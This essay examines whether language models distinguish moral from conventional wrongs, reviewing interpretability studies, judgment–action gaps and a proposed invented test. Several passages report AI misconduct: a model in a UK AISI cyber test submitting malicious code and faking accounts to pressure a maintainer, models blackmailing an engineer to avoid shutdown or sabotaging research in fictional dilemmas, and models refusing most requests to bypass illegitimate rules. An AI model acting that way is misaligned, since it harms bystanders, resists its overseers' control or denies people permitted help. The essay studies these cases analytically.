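Sixty-eight students in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong, and raters picked the best explanation for each. GPT-4 answered the same question, and the researchers used its first response. Then 286 American adults compared the pairs of explanations without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

The adults preferred GPT-4's explanations on seven of ten qualities. They rated the explanations more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy, thought their author more virtuous and a better person, and agreed with them more. The preference was consistent but modest. On a scale from −10 (always choosing the computer) to 10 (always choosing the student), the median for overall quality was −1.4. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, 80 percent of participants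 identified the computer's explanation more than half the time. Many said they recognized it by its wording or length.

This result was striking in 2024, but it measures how good readers found GPT-4's explanations, not whether GPT-4 could tell moral transgressions from conventional ones. Readers might like a moving paragraph on how wearing a T-shirt to a funeral insults the dead, even if it treats a dress code as a moral law. GPT-4 was asked only why the act was or wasn't wrong, not whether it would still be wrong if the family had told everyone to dress casually.

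The comparison is even less informative about conventions because one of the researchers' criteria for choosing students' explanations was that they give at least one moral reason, even for conventional transgressions. A student who wrote only that eating with your fingers is fine wherever people do it would have given a poor answer by this criterion, although Turiel's standards would make it an excellent one.

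Readers preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly on moral transgressions than on conventional ones, but that could mean either that GPT-4 wrote better about harm or that the students wrote worse about it.

Impressive reasons can also have little to do with the case. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic moral dilemmas, using Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Most adults reason at the fourth of his six stages, which emphasizes law and social order. The models' responses nearly all belonged to the fifth and sixth, which Kohlberg called "post-conventional" because people at those stages appeal to principles above the law. ("Conventional" here is Kohlberg's term for a level of development, not Turiel's term for a kind of rule.)

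Small models sounded as principled as large ones, and each model's responses to very different dilemmas were almost interchangeable. Some models chose actions that contradicted the reasons they had just given. The models' justifications look more like a way of talking about morality than reasoning about a particular case, which is a reason to give them less weight than a four-year-old's "because it hurts".

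### Looking inside the models

Some researchers examine the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, rather than relying on its answer alone. At each step, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If stories about cruelty usually fall on one side of this space and stories about table manners on the other, a direction in the space separates them.

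Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in 14 models. They used about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations and, following Turiel, about 200 breaches of social norms as a control. To find a direction for care, for example, they averaged a model's internal states over the care scenarios and subtracted the average over the comparison scenarios.

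They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern. In all seven models that had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, each of the five foundations was distinguishable from the social norms. The separation was slight in places, though. The researchers report only that a moral post would score higher than a comparison item more than 55 percent of the time, when chance would give 50.

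The directions also affect models' answers. Yu and colleagues added a foundation's direction to a model's internal state while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of the direction steadily shifted the model's answers about that foundation in the way they expected.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found that the directions for different moral concerns are also partly aligned. For each of six moral foundations, he trained a simple classifier to tell moral sentences from neutral sentences on similar topics. He then measured how closely the six resulting directions aligned, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment.

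However, his comparison included no breaches of convention, so the shared component might respond to anything people disapprove of, including wearing pajamas to school. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the component might reflect emotional charge instead of morality.

Neither study shows that a model treats harm as wrong regardless of what an authority says. A direction that separates cruelty from table manners shows that the model represents what a story is about, but a model could do this without representing whether an authority could make cruelty right.

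In moral foundations theory, "authority" names a topic, respect for people in charge, as in the survey's story about a girl who takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders. A model can therefore have separate directions for care and authority without thinking that cruelty would be wrong even if an authority allowed it.

### One mechanism for every verdict

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, November 2026) examines whether models use the same internal components to judge a theft and a rude remark. Sackris had asked a similar question about human brains, but researchers can switch off parts of a language model and observe the effect.

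The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only a few words. One moral pair is about comforting or mocking a crying child, and one etiquette pair is about greeting or avoiding the host at a party. Other pairs concerned prudence, taste or the use of evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed. Fourteen fairly small models then completed sentences such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", and the researchers measured how strongly each model favored words like "right" over words like "wrong".

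These models contain hundreds of components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to later ones. To measure how much a head affects the verdict, Liga and colleagues ran a model on the phrase about mocking but replaced that head's output with its output from the phrase about comforting. If the verdict became more favorable, the head had helped produce the original verdict.

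In each model, they had used separate phrases to pick out ten heads that seemed especially tied to morality. For every new pair, they calculated those ten heads' share of the total effect of all the heads, then divided the average share for moral pairs by the average for the other standards. Heads that specialized in morality would give a ratio well above 1. Across the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 when the sentence ended in "morally" and 0.90 when the word was missing.

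Disabling the ten heads also weakened the models' preferences on etiquette, prudence and the other non-moral topics at least as much as their moral preferences. Without the word "morally", the heads had as large an effect even on cases that didn't involve anyone's behavior, such as winning or losing a raffle. They seem to be part of a general mechanism for distinguishing good from bad.

Liga and colleagues also examined smaller patterns of activity that had seemed moral because they were stronger for moral sentences than for neutral ones. Most responded to the word "morally", and were almost as active when the researchers added it to a phrase about a harvest. Comparing moral text only with neutral text can therefore lead researchers to label components "moral" when they are responding to a particular word.

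But the models usually identified which standard was at stake. When they completed a phrase with "is a matter of", the most likely of the five standards matched the human raters' choice 81 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The shared heads therefore don't show that models fail to distinguish morality from manners, just as shared brain areas don't show that people fail to.

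This knowledge had only a small effect on the verdicts. The researchers could remove or swap the internal direction that carried it in eight models, and doing so weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11 percent in seven of them.

Other pairs differed only in who would get hurt, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. In 11 of 28 comparisons, the models favored the better act more strongly when other people were at risk, and they favored it less strongly in none. This contrast is a little closer to Turiel's idea of the moral domain, because it concerns what people do to one another.

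The study still leaves open what the models take the wrongness to depend on. A model can classify avoiding the host as a matter of manners but still answer that it would be rude even if the host had asked guests to go straight to the food. The largest model tested was also far smaller than the best current ones, and the researchers had the models complete sentences rather than answer questions in conversation.

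### Condemning an act and helping with it

Many people do things they sincerely call wrong, so a model's answers may be a poor guide to how it acts. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* distinguishes the ability to recognize which reasons support an action from the disposition to act on them, and either can exist without the other.

In the second part of *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, GPT-5 could carry out tasks for users as well as answer questions about the taboo stories. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but frequently helped with them when a user directly asked. It always refused in a control scenario where the user had openly malicious intentions.

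The researchers consider this gap between judgment and action a serious problem for making models behave as intended, but it may not be an inconsistency. A vegetarian waiter can think it is wrong to eat meat and still bring a customer a steak. GPT-5 condemned harmless taboos, as many of Haidt's participants did, but its refusals were closer to Turiel's definition of morality, at least if the one malicious request is typical.

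In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) found a mismatch in the other direction. He asked 18 versions of language models for help in getting around rules that did not deserve obedience, because an illegitimate authority had imposed the rule, the rule was deeply unjust or absurd, or the case was a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 percent of these requests, including ones that raised no separate safety concern. Yet in 57.5 percent of cases they discussed the reason the rule did not deserve obedience.

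Judging these models by their refusals alone would underestimate what they can recognize. In refusing to help people break rules, they resemble a child who insists on obeying every rule, however silly and whoever made it, and so seems not to understand conventions. The discussions that accompany the refusals often don't give that impression. Companies train models to be cautious about helping people break rules, so a refusal may reflect that caution more than any view of the rule.

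A more serious case came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

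The institute's researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

While attacking, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the test. But a model that says, when asked, that real people would be harmed can hardly be relying on a settled belief that nobody is real. The attacks would be less troubling if such a belief explained them, since deceiving an imaginary maintainer hurts nobody. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behavior as important evidence that a model doesn't reliably act as intended, even when its reasoning mentions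 a simulation.

Someone who had only interviewed Mythos 5 about the attack would often have heard that the attack would harm real people, which is the kind of reason Turiel counted as moral. They would have had little warning of what the model would do.

Mythos 5 may still have the concept of a moral wrong, just as a burglar may who admits that burglary is wrong. The targets in the recreated situations really were simulated, but the model had reasoned in the same way about the real maintainer in July. The incident also doesn't show which kind of rule the model disregarded, because the attack exceeded limits that the testers had set and could have changed, but also targeted a bystander, whom the testers had no right to let the model harm.

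## What would a language model's success show?

Suppose a current language model answers every question in Turiel's interview correctly. The same answers would be fairly good evidence that a four-year-old has a moral concept, but they are weaker evidence for the model because its training data very probably included them.

Psychologists and philosophers have written about this test for almost fifty years, and much of their work is probably in a model's training text. It includes the test's stories and questions, the answers that count as moral, and the critics' objections. A four-year-old taking the test may have been told many times not to hit people, but won't have read how the answers are scored.

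A model may produce a convincing copy of moral reasoning without reasoning morally. Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues call this general difficulty the "facsimile problem" in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which *Nature* published in 2026. According to a 2026 article in the UAB Reporter, from May's university, the researchers distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that tests define moral competence in different ways and so lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

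Haas and her colleagues recommend testing models on questions they have not seen, designed so that they can't succeed just by predicting the expected answer. In one example, artificial insemination makes a father the half-brother of his own child. A model that has only learned how people talk about incest might condemn this as incest, although nobody has sex with a relative.

### A list of wrongs, or what makes them wrong

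Suppose a model is trained on thousands of short judgments, such as that it is wrong to hit a classmate or read your sister's diary, but fine to borrow a pencil if the owner agrees. The model could learn to give these answers in at least two ways. It could learn which acts people condemn and judge a new act like the familiar one whose description has the most similar wording. Or it could learn that people condemn acts that hurt or wrong somebody.

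Both methods fit the examples. They give different answers only about acts that sound bad but wrong nobody, or that sound innocent but hurt someone. Such acts are fairly rare in ordinary writing, so a developer could add a million more examples without making the model much more likely to learn the second method. A high score on new examples of the same kind wouldn't show which method the model had learned.

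Delphi is an early example of the problem. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained this system on a large collection of people's moral judgments to give short verdicts on everyday situations. In *Discerning What Matters* (2026), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues grant that Delphi models common moral intuitions effectively, but deny that this shows deeper competence. They compare such systems to one that predicts how people answer math questions. Many people wrongly believe that division always makes numbers smaller, so a perfect predictor would give that answer too.

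Kilov and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues of models with "superhuman" scores on a set of ethics questions. The models made moral errors that people rarely make, and the researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a question without changing anything morally important. One would expect this from a model that relied on wording.

Newer models, however, train on text that contains people's reasons as well as their verdicts, and developers can add more reasons. If a model learns something from reasons that it would not learn from a list of verdicts, the difference should show up in situations unlike the ones it trained on.

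### Does it help to give reasons?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and some models blackmailed him. Other dilemmas gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

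The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved properly. Its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new transcripts using instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. This time the rate fell to about 3 percent. The assistant did the right thing in both sets, but was more likely to explain why in the second.

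In another set of training data, users described situations in which they, not the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice. Training on this advice matched the best result from the dilemma transcripts with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had improved scores on the test but had not reduced misbehavior in such audits.

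The poor result from the first set is roughly what we should expect if a model learns "don't blackmail engineers" as one more rule on a list. The model evidently learned something more general from the advice, but it is less clear what. It may have become more responsive to the considerations that make blackmail wrong. It may also have developed a habit of looking for an ethical problem before acting, or a fuller picture of how an assistant called Claude is supposed to behave.

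Some evidence supports the last possibility. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 was much less likely to sabotage cancer research in a fictional scenario when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. The AI's name doesn't affect whether the sabotage is wrong, so this looks like a failure of generalizability, though in the model's conduct rather than in its judgments. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misconduct with fictional stories about admirable AIs, many of them unrelated to blackmail.

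The content of the advice mattered a lot. The researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When they left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, so merely talking about other people's dilemmas did little to reduce misconduct. But the researchers did not ask the trained models in any of these experiments whether blackmail would still be wrong if the company allowed it.

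### Stories that point to what matters

A person who witnesses a wrong has to notice it before judging it. Someone who reads about one in a psychology experiment usually doesn't, because the story has already picked out what matters. In a 2025 version of their paper, Kilov and colleagues describe five ways in which authors do this:

- They include only details whose moral importance is obvious.
- They use loaded verbs such as "steal" and "lie".
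- They present the situation as a dilemma and end with a question that calls for a judgment.
- They leave out eye-catching but irrelevant details, such as the weather.
- They rely on readers to assume that anything they do mention is there for a reason.

Turiel's stories do nearly all of these things, which makes the task easier for a model that relies on familiar words.

In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues gave 12 published stories to six models and 22 members of the public. They asked both groups to identify the morally relevant features of each story, say how important each feature was, explain why it mattered, give an overall judgment, and name any further information that would help. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers. Four of the six models beat the public at identifying relevant features, and no model did worse than the public on any of the five tasks.

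For the second experiment, the researchers took stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o remove the morally loaded language. A moral philosopher picked the best 12. This time three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, did worse than the public at identifying relevant features. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing them. The other three models were about as good as the public at both.

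The reversal was modest. By a rough calculation from the researchers' estimates, Claude's list of features would win about 41 percent of comparisons with a list from a member of the public, while GPT-4o's would have won about 58 percent in the first experiment.

The cause of the reversal is also unclear. The second set of stories was new to the models and lacked the usual moral vocabulary, and either change could have made the stories harder. According to the abstract, relevant features were embedded among irrelevant details. The 2025 version listed adding such details as a step in writing the stories, but the 2026 version does not. So the experiment does not isolate the effect of the irrelevant details.

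Professional philosophers also responded to the new stories, and the raters judged their answers no better than the public's. Philosophers may have no special skill at this, or the raters may have been unable to recognize such skill, in which case their ratings are a poor measure of the models as well.

The models in both experiments are now old, and Cosmos Institute's essay argues that the best current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. Seth Lazar, who worked on both experiments, has since helped make a similar case in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar 2026). The paper reanalyzed a test in which philosophers had written a checklist of what a good answer to each dilemma should include. When three leading models discussed the dilemmas freely, their answers earned about 70 percent of the available credit. When the models were asked to write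 checklists themselves, they covered 84 to 89 percent of what was on the philosophers' lists, so they had apparently left out of their answers some considerations they could identify as relevant.

Yet a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, covered 81 percent. Either this kind of moral knowledge is easy to acquire, or a long enough checklist will cover most of what a philosopher thinks of. In either case, the score doesn't measure how well a model decides which considerations matter most. Zhu and Lazar leave open whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

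Irrelevant material can affect a language model's moral judgments. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes tests that add short, emotional anecdotes to unrelated moral questions. Zhu and Lazar report that these additions shifted models' judgments by more than 30 percent, even in cases with little moral ambiguity.

### Can a model get the concept from text?

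Some philosophers would say that models obviously have the grasp of moral concepts these experiments test for. In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue that a model acquires moral concepts just by learning to predict text, before any company trains it to behave well.

Pock and colleagues hold that a concept is a network of relations. The concept of fairness consists of its connections with impartiality, effort, reward and much else, and a child learns it by picking up these connections from other people. On their theory, values are "social objects" that a society creates and keeps revising, largely through language, and a model that learns to predict enough of a society's writing has to learn the same connections. Pock and colleagues conclude that such a model already grasps morality "in concept", and that later training removes some of the moral outlooks it contains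 rather than giving it values for the first time.

The argument helps in thinking about Turiel's test. People's writing connects pushing with injuries and victims, and wearing pajamas to school with dress codes. A model that has learned these connections has more information than a list of forbidden acts would provide, and may be able to infer what would change if a school dropped a rule.

But the theory makes it difficult to say what a mistake would be. Pock and colleagues imagine a model like Delphi judging that it is fine to help a friend spread fake news. They suggest that we might treat this answer as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society, instead of correcting it as an error. Some people probably do think it is fine. But if we can always excuse a model's answer by finding people who agree with it, then no answer could show that the model lacks the concept, and passing Turiel's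 test would not be evidence that the model has it.

One might also object that treating morality as a social object turns it into an elaborate convention. The model could identify what people call wrong, like the anthropologist in Levy's argument about psychopaths, but would not itself judge anything wrong. Pock and colleagues can accept much of this, because their argument concerns having the concept of a moral wrong, not holding moral beliefs.

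The comparison with psychopaths suggests a less generous view. Jack Henry Abbott, a criminal diagnosed with psychopathy, wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only through words, reading and his imagination. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, compares people like Abbott with AI agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve the goals they are given. Both can be good at working out how to achieve their goals, and can imitate guilt or compassion without feeling it. Nerantzi also holds that understanding what it is to harm someone requires experience of pain. If so, a model that has never felt pain cannot fully understand why pushing a child is wrong, however good its answers are.

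Nerantzi does not take the comparison literally. Psychopaths are conscious humans who could in principle have moral emotions, whereas we don't have enough evidence that AI systems feel anything. The comparison also fits psychopaths who plan carefully and stay out of trouble better than the impulsive offenders in many prison studies.

But the evidence from psychopaths is too weak to support the comparison. Nerantzi takes Blair's studies to show that psychopaths treat every transgression as conventional, but Blair's adult participants mostly made the opposite error, treating conventional transgressions as moral, and later research suggests that any deficit is small. The evidence therefore gives little reason to think that a lack of moral emotion prevents someone from telling moral rules from conventional ones.

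The claim about pain is also open to question. People born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that it is wrong to break somebody's leg. But they know what it is like to be frightened or miserable, and a model may not. If understanding harm requires *some* bad experience, their case does not show that a model can understand it. Asking the model more questions about swings could not settle this disagreement, but better questions could show what its answers depend on.

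### An act nobody has heard of

To rule out memorized verdicts, a researcher can invent an act. Suppose every bedroom door in the town of Orrin has a clay disc on the outside. Ana turns the disc on her neighbor's door while he is asleep. In one version, this shuts off the warm air, and he wakes with painful cramps. In the other, it changes the color of a hallway lamp. A model's training data is unlikely to include opinions about turning clay discs, so the model has to use the facts in the story, as Fedra and Schmidt's five-year-olds had to use the facts about the toy elephant.

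The researcher then varies three other things. The town where Ana turns the disc either has a rule against it or doesn't. The mayor has either said that anyone may turn discs tonight or said nothing. And the town is either Orrin or one across the river, where the doors work the same way. With two versions of the harm, this makes 16 stories. Because every combination occurs, the researcher can see the effect of each change with everything else held fixed.

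A fifth change tests whether the model relies on wording. In half of the stories, the townspeople call the act "tipping the disc". In the other half, they call it "robbing the door", and the story includes an explanation that this is an old name that has nothing to do with theft.

The table gives invented results for two imaginary models. The numbers are the percentage of answers that call the act wrong.

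| Version of the story | Model A, "tipping" | Model A, "robbing" | Model B, "tipping" | Model B, "robbing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes cramps; forbidden, no permission | 97 | 98 | 70 | 97 |
| Causes cramps; no rule, mayor permits it | 92 | 94 | 22 | 91 |
| Changes a lamp; forbidden, no permission | 60 | 63 | 68 | 96 |
| Changes a lamp; no rule, mayor permits it | 4 | 6 | 20 | 90 |

When the act has its innocent name, removing the rule and adding the mayor's permission lowers Model A's figure by 5 points if turning the disc causes cramps, but by 56 points if it changes a lamp. The moral–conventional distinction predicts this difference. Model B's figure falls by 48 points in both cases, so its answers depend on the rule and the permission but not on the neighbor's pain. When the act is called "robbing", Model B condemns it in nearly every case.

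Both models might answer every question about swings and pajamas correctly. In the usual stories, the acts that hurt people also have familiar, bad-sounding names, so a model can do well by relying on either the harm or the name.

Model A may still have learned only the overly simple rule that causing pain is wrong. Further versions should therefore change details that ought to matter. For example, the neighbor might have asked Ana to wake him this way, or it might be the only way to wake him during a fire. In another version, the mayor announces the disc-turning a week ahead, and everybody sleeps somewhere else that night. The permission should change the answer in that version, because nobody will get cramps. Southwood's account allows for this kind of indirect dependence on social practice.

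Haas and her colleagues likewise want tests to include both relevant and irrelevant changes. Deceiving your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Some changes are harder to classify. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes stories that keep the physical consequences the same but spell out the benefits of breaking a rule, depict suffering vividly or alter the relationship between the people involved. Many people think that we owe more to a sister than to a stranger, so a model that changes its answer when a sister replaces a stranger in the story is not obviously mistaken. Researchers have to decide in advance which changes should matter, and that is partly a moral question.

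They can also put the sentence about cramps in the middle of a long description of Orrin's heating system. If the model says that turning the disc is fine, they should ask it what happened to the neighbor. A model that missed his cramps has a different problem from one that noticed them but judged them acceptable because the mayor gave permission.

The stories will soon become familiar to models if researchers publish them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 studies of models' moral abilities and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases, which later models may have trained on. A program that generated new towns and acts for every test would avoid this.

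Even so, a model might recognize Turiel's questions in their new setting and know which answers psychologists expect. But to apply that knowledge to Orrin, it would have to work out who gets hurt, whether that person agreed to it and whether the mayor's announcement changes anything. This is much of what we would expect from someone who has the concept. Success would still not show whether the model believes that hurting the neighbor is wrong or only knows that people would say so.

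### Rewording, reasons and conduct

A model's judgments should also stay the same when the researcher changes how the question is asked. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that models tend to answer "no" more often than "yes" to moral dilemmas and to favor doing nothing. A model biased toward "no" could seem strict when asked "Is it OK to turn the disc?" and lenient when asked "Is it wrong to turn the disc?", so the researcher needs to ask both. Haas and her colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions when the format changed between multiple choice and a brief, open-ended response. Yet according to Snoswell and colleagues, only 41 percent of studies checked whether models' judgments were consistent.

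Slightly more, 48 percent, asked models to justify their verdicts. A justification can score well because it is well written, so it is better to test whether the verdict depends on the reason given. If a model says that turning the disc is wrong because it causes cramps, the researcher can change the case so that it causes none and ask again. The model may still say that turning the disc is wrong, but now because it invades the neighbor's privacy. This may be a second reason for the verdict, so the researcher can test it too by adding that everyone in Orrin regards the outside of a door as public. If the model gives a new reason each time the researcher removes the last one, its verdict probably does not depend on any of them.

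The last check is what the model does. A researcher could put it in charge of Orrin's heating and give it an energy-saving target that it can reach faster by turning discs while people sleep. Anthropic's experience suggests that good answers in conversation do not guarantee good conduct in such a role. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Claude 4's training in avoiding harm consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. They think the lack of training with tools was largely responsible for the model's misconduct in the blackmail dilemmas, where it could act.

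### When the operator says it is allowed

Models often work for an operator, a business that builds a product on the model and gives it standing instructions. Suppose Orrin's heating company tells the model it may turn any disc it likes, and the model does so. The model seems to have failed the question about authority independence, because it stopped treating the act as wrong once someone in charge allowed it.

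But the model may have thought that the company had the residents' consent. Or it may have thought that turning the discs was wrong but that the decision wasn't its to make, as a civil servant may carry out a policy after arguing against it. Developers sometimes encourage such deference. To generate their best dilemma transcripts, Kutasov and colleagues instructed the model to object loudly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. A model that learned to defer like this might follow the company's instructions while thinking they were wrong. Obeying could be a mistake, but not one that comes from thinking that permission makes hurting people right.

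So the researcher has to test the model's judgment separately from its conduct. If the model says that the residents will get cramps and haven't agreed to this, but that turning the discs is still fine because the company allows it, then its judgment does depend on authority. If it says that turning the discs is wrong but turns them anyway, it has given the moral answer and failed to act on it.

Refusals are just as hard to interpret. The model might refuse because the request contains the word "robbing", or because its developer trained it to be cautious about anything that breaks a rule, as may have happened with the models Pattison tested. The assistant in Anthropic's first set of transcripts never took the wrongful option, but sometimes it ignored the possibility, and avoiding a wrongful act doesn't by itself show a grasp of why the act is wrong.

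The researcher can test whether harm is the reason for a refusal by repeating the request in the version where turning the disc only changes the color of a lamp, the town has no rule against it and the neighbors don't mind. A model that refused because of the cramps should now agree. If it still refuses, the cramps may have had nothing to do with its first refusal.
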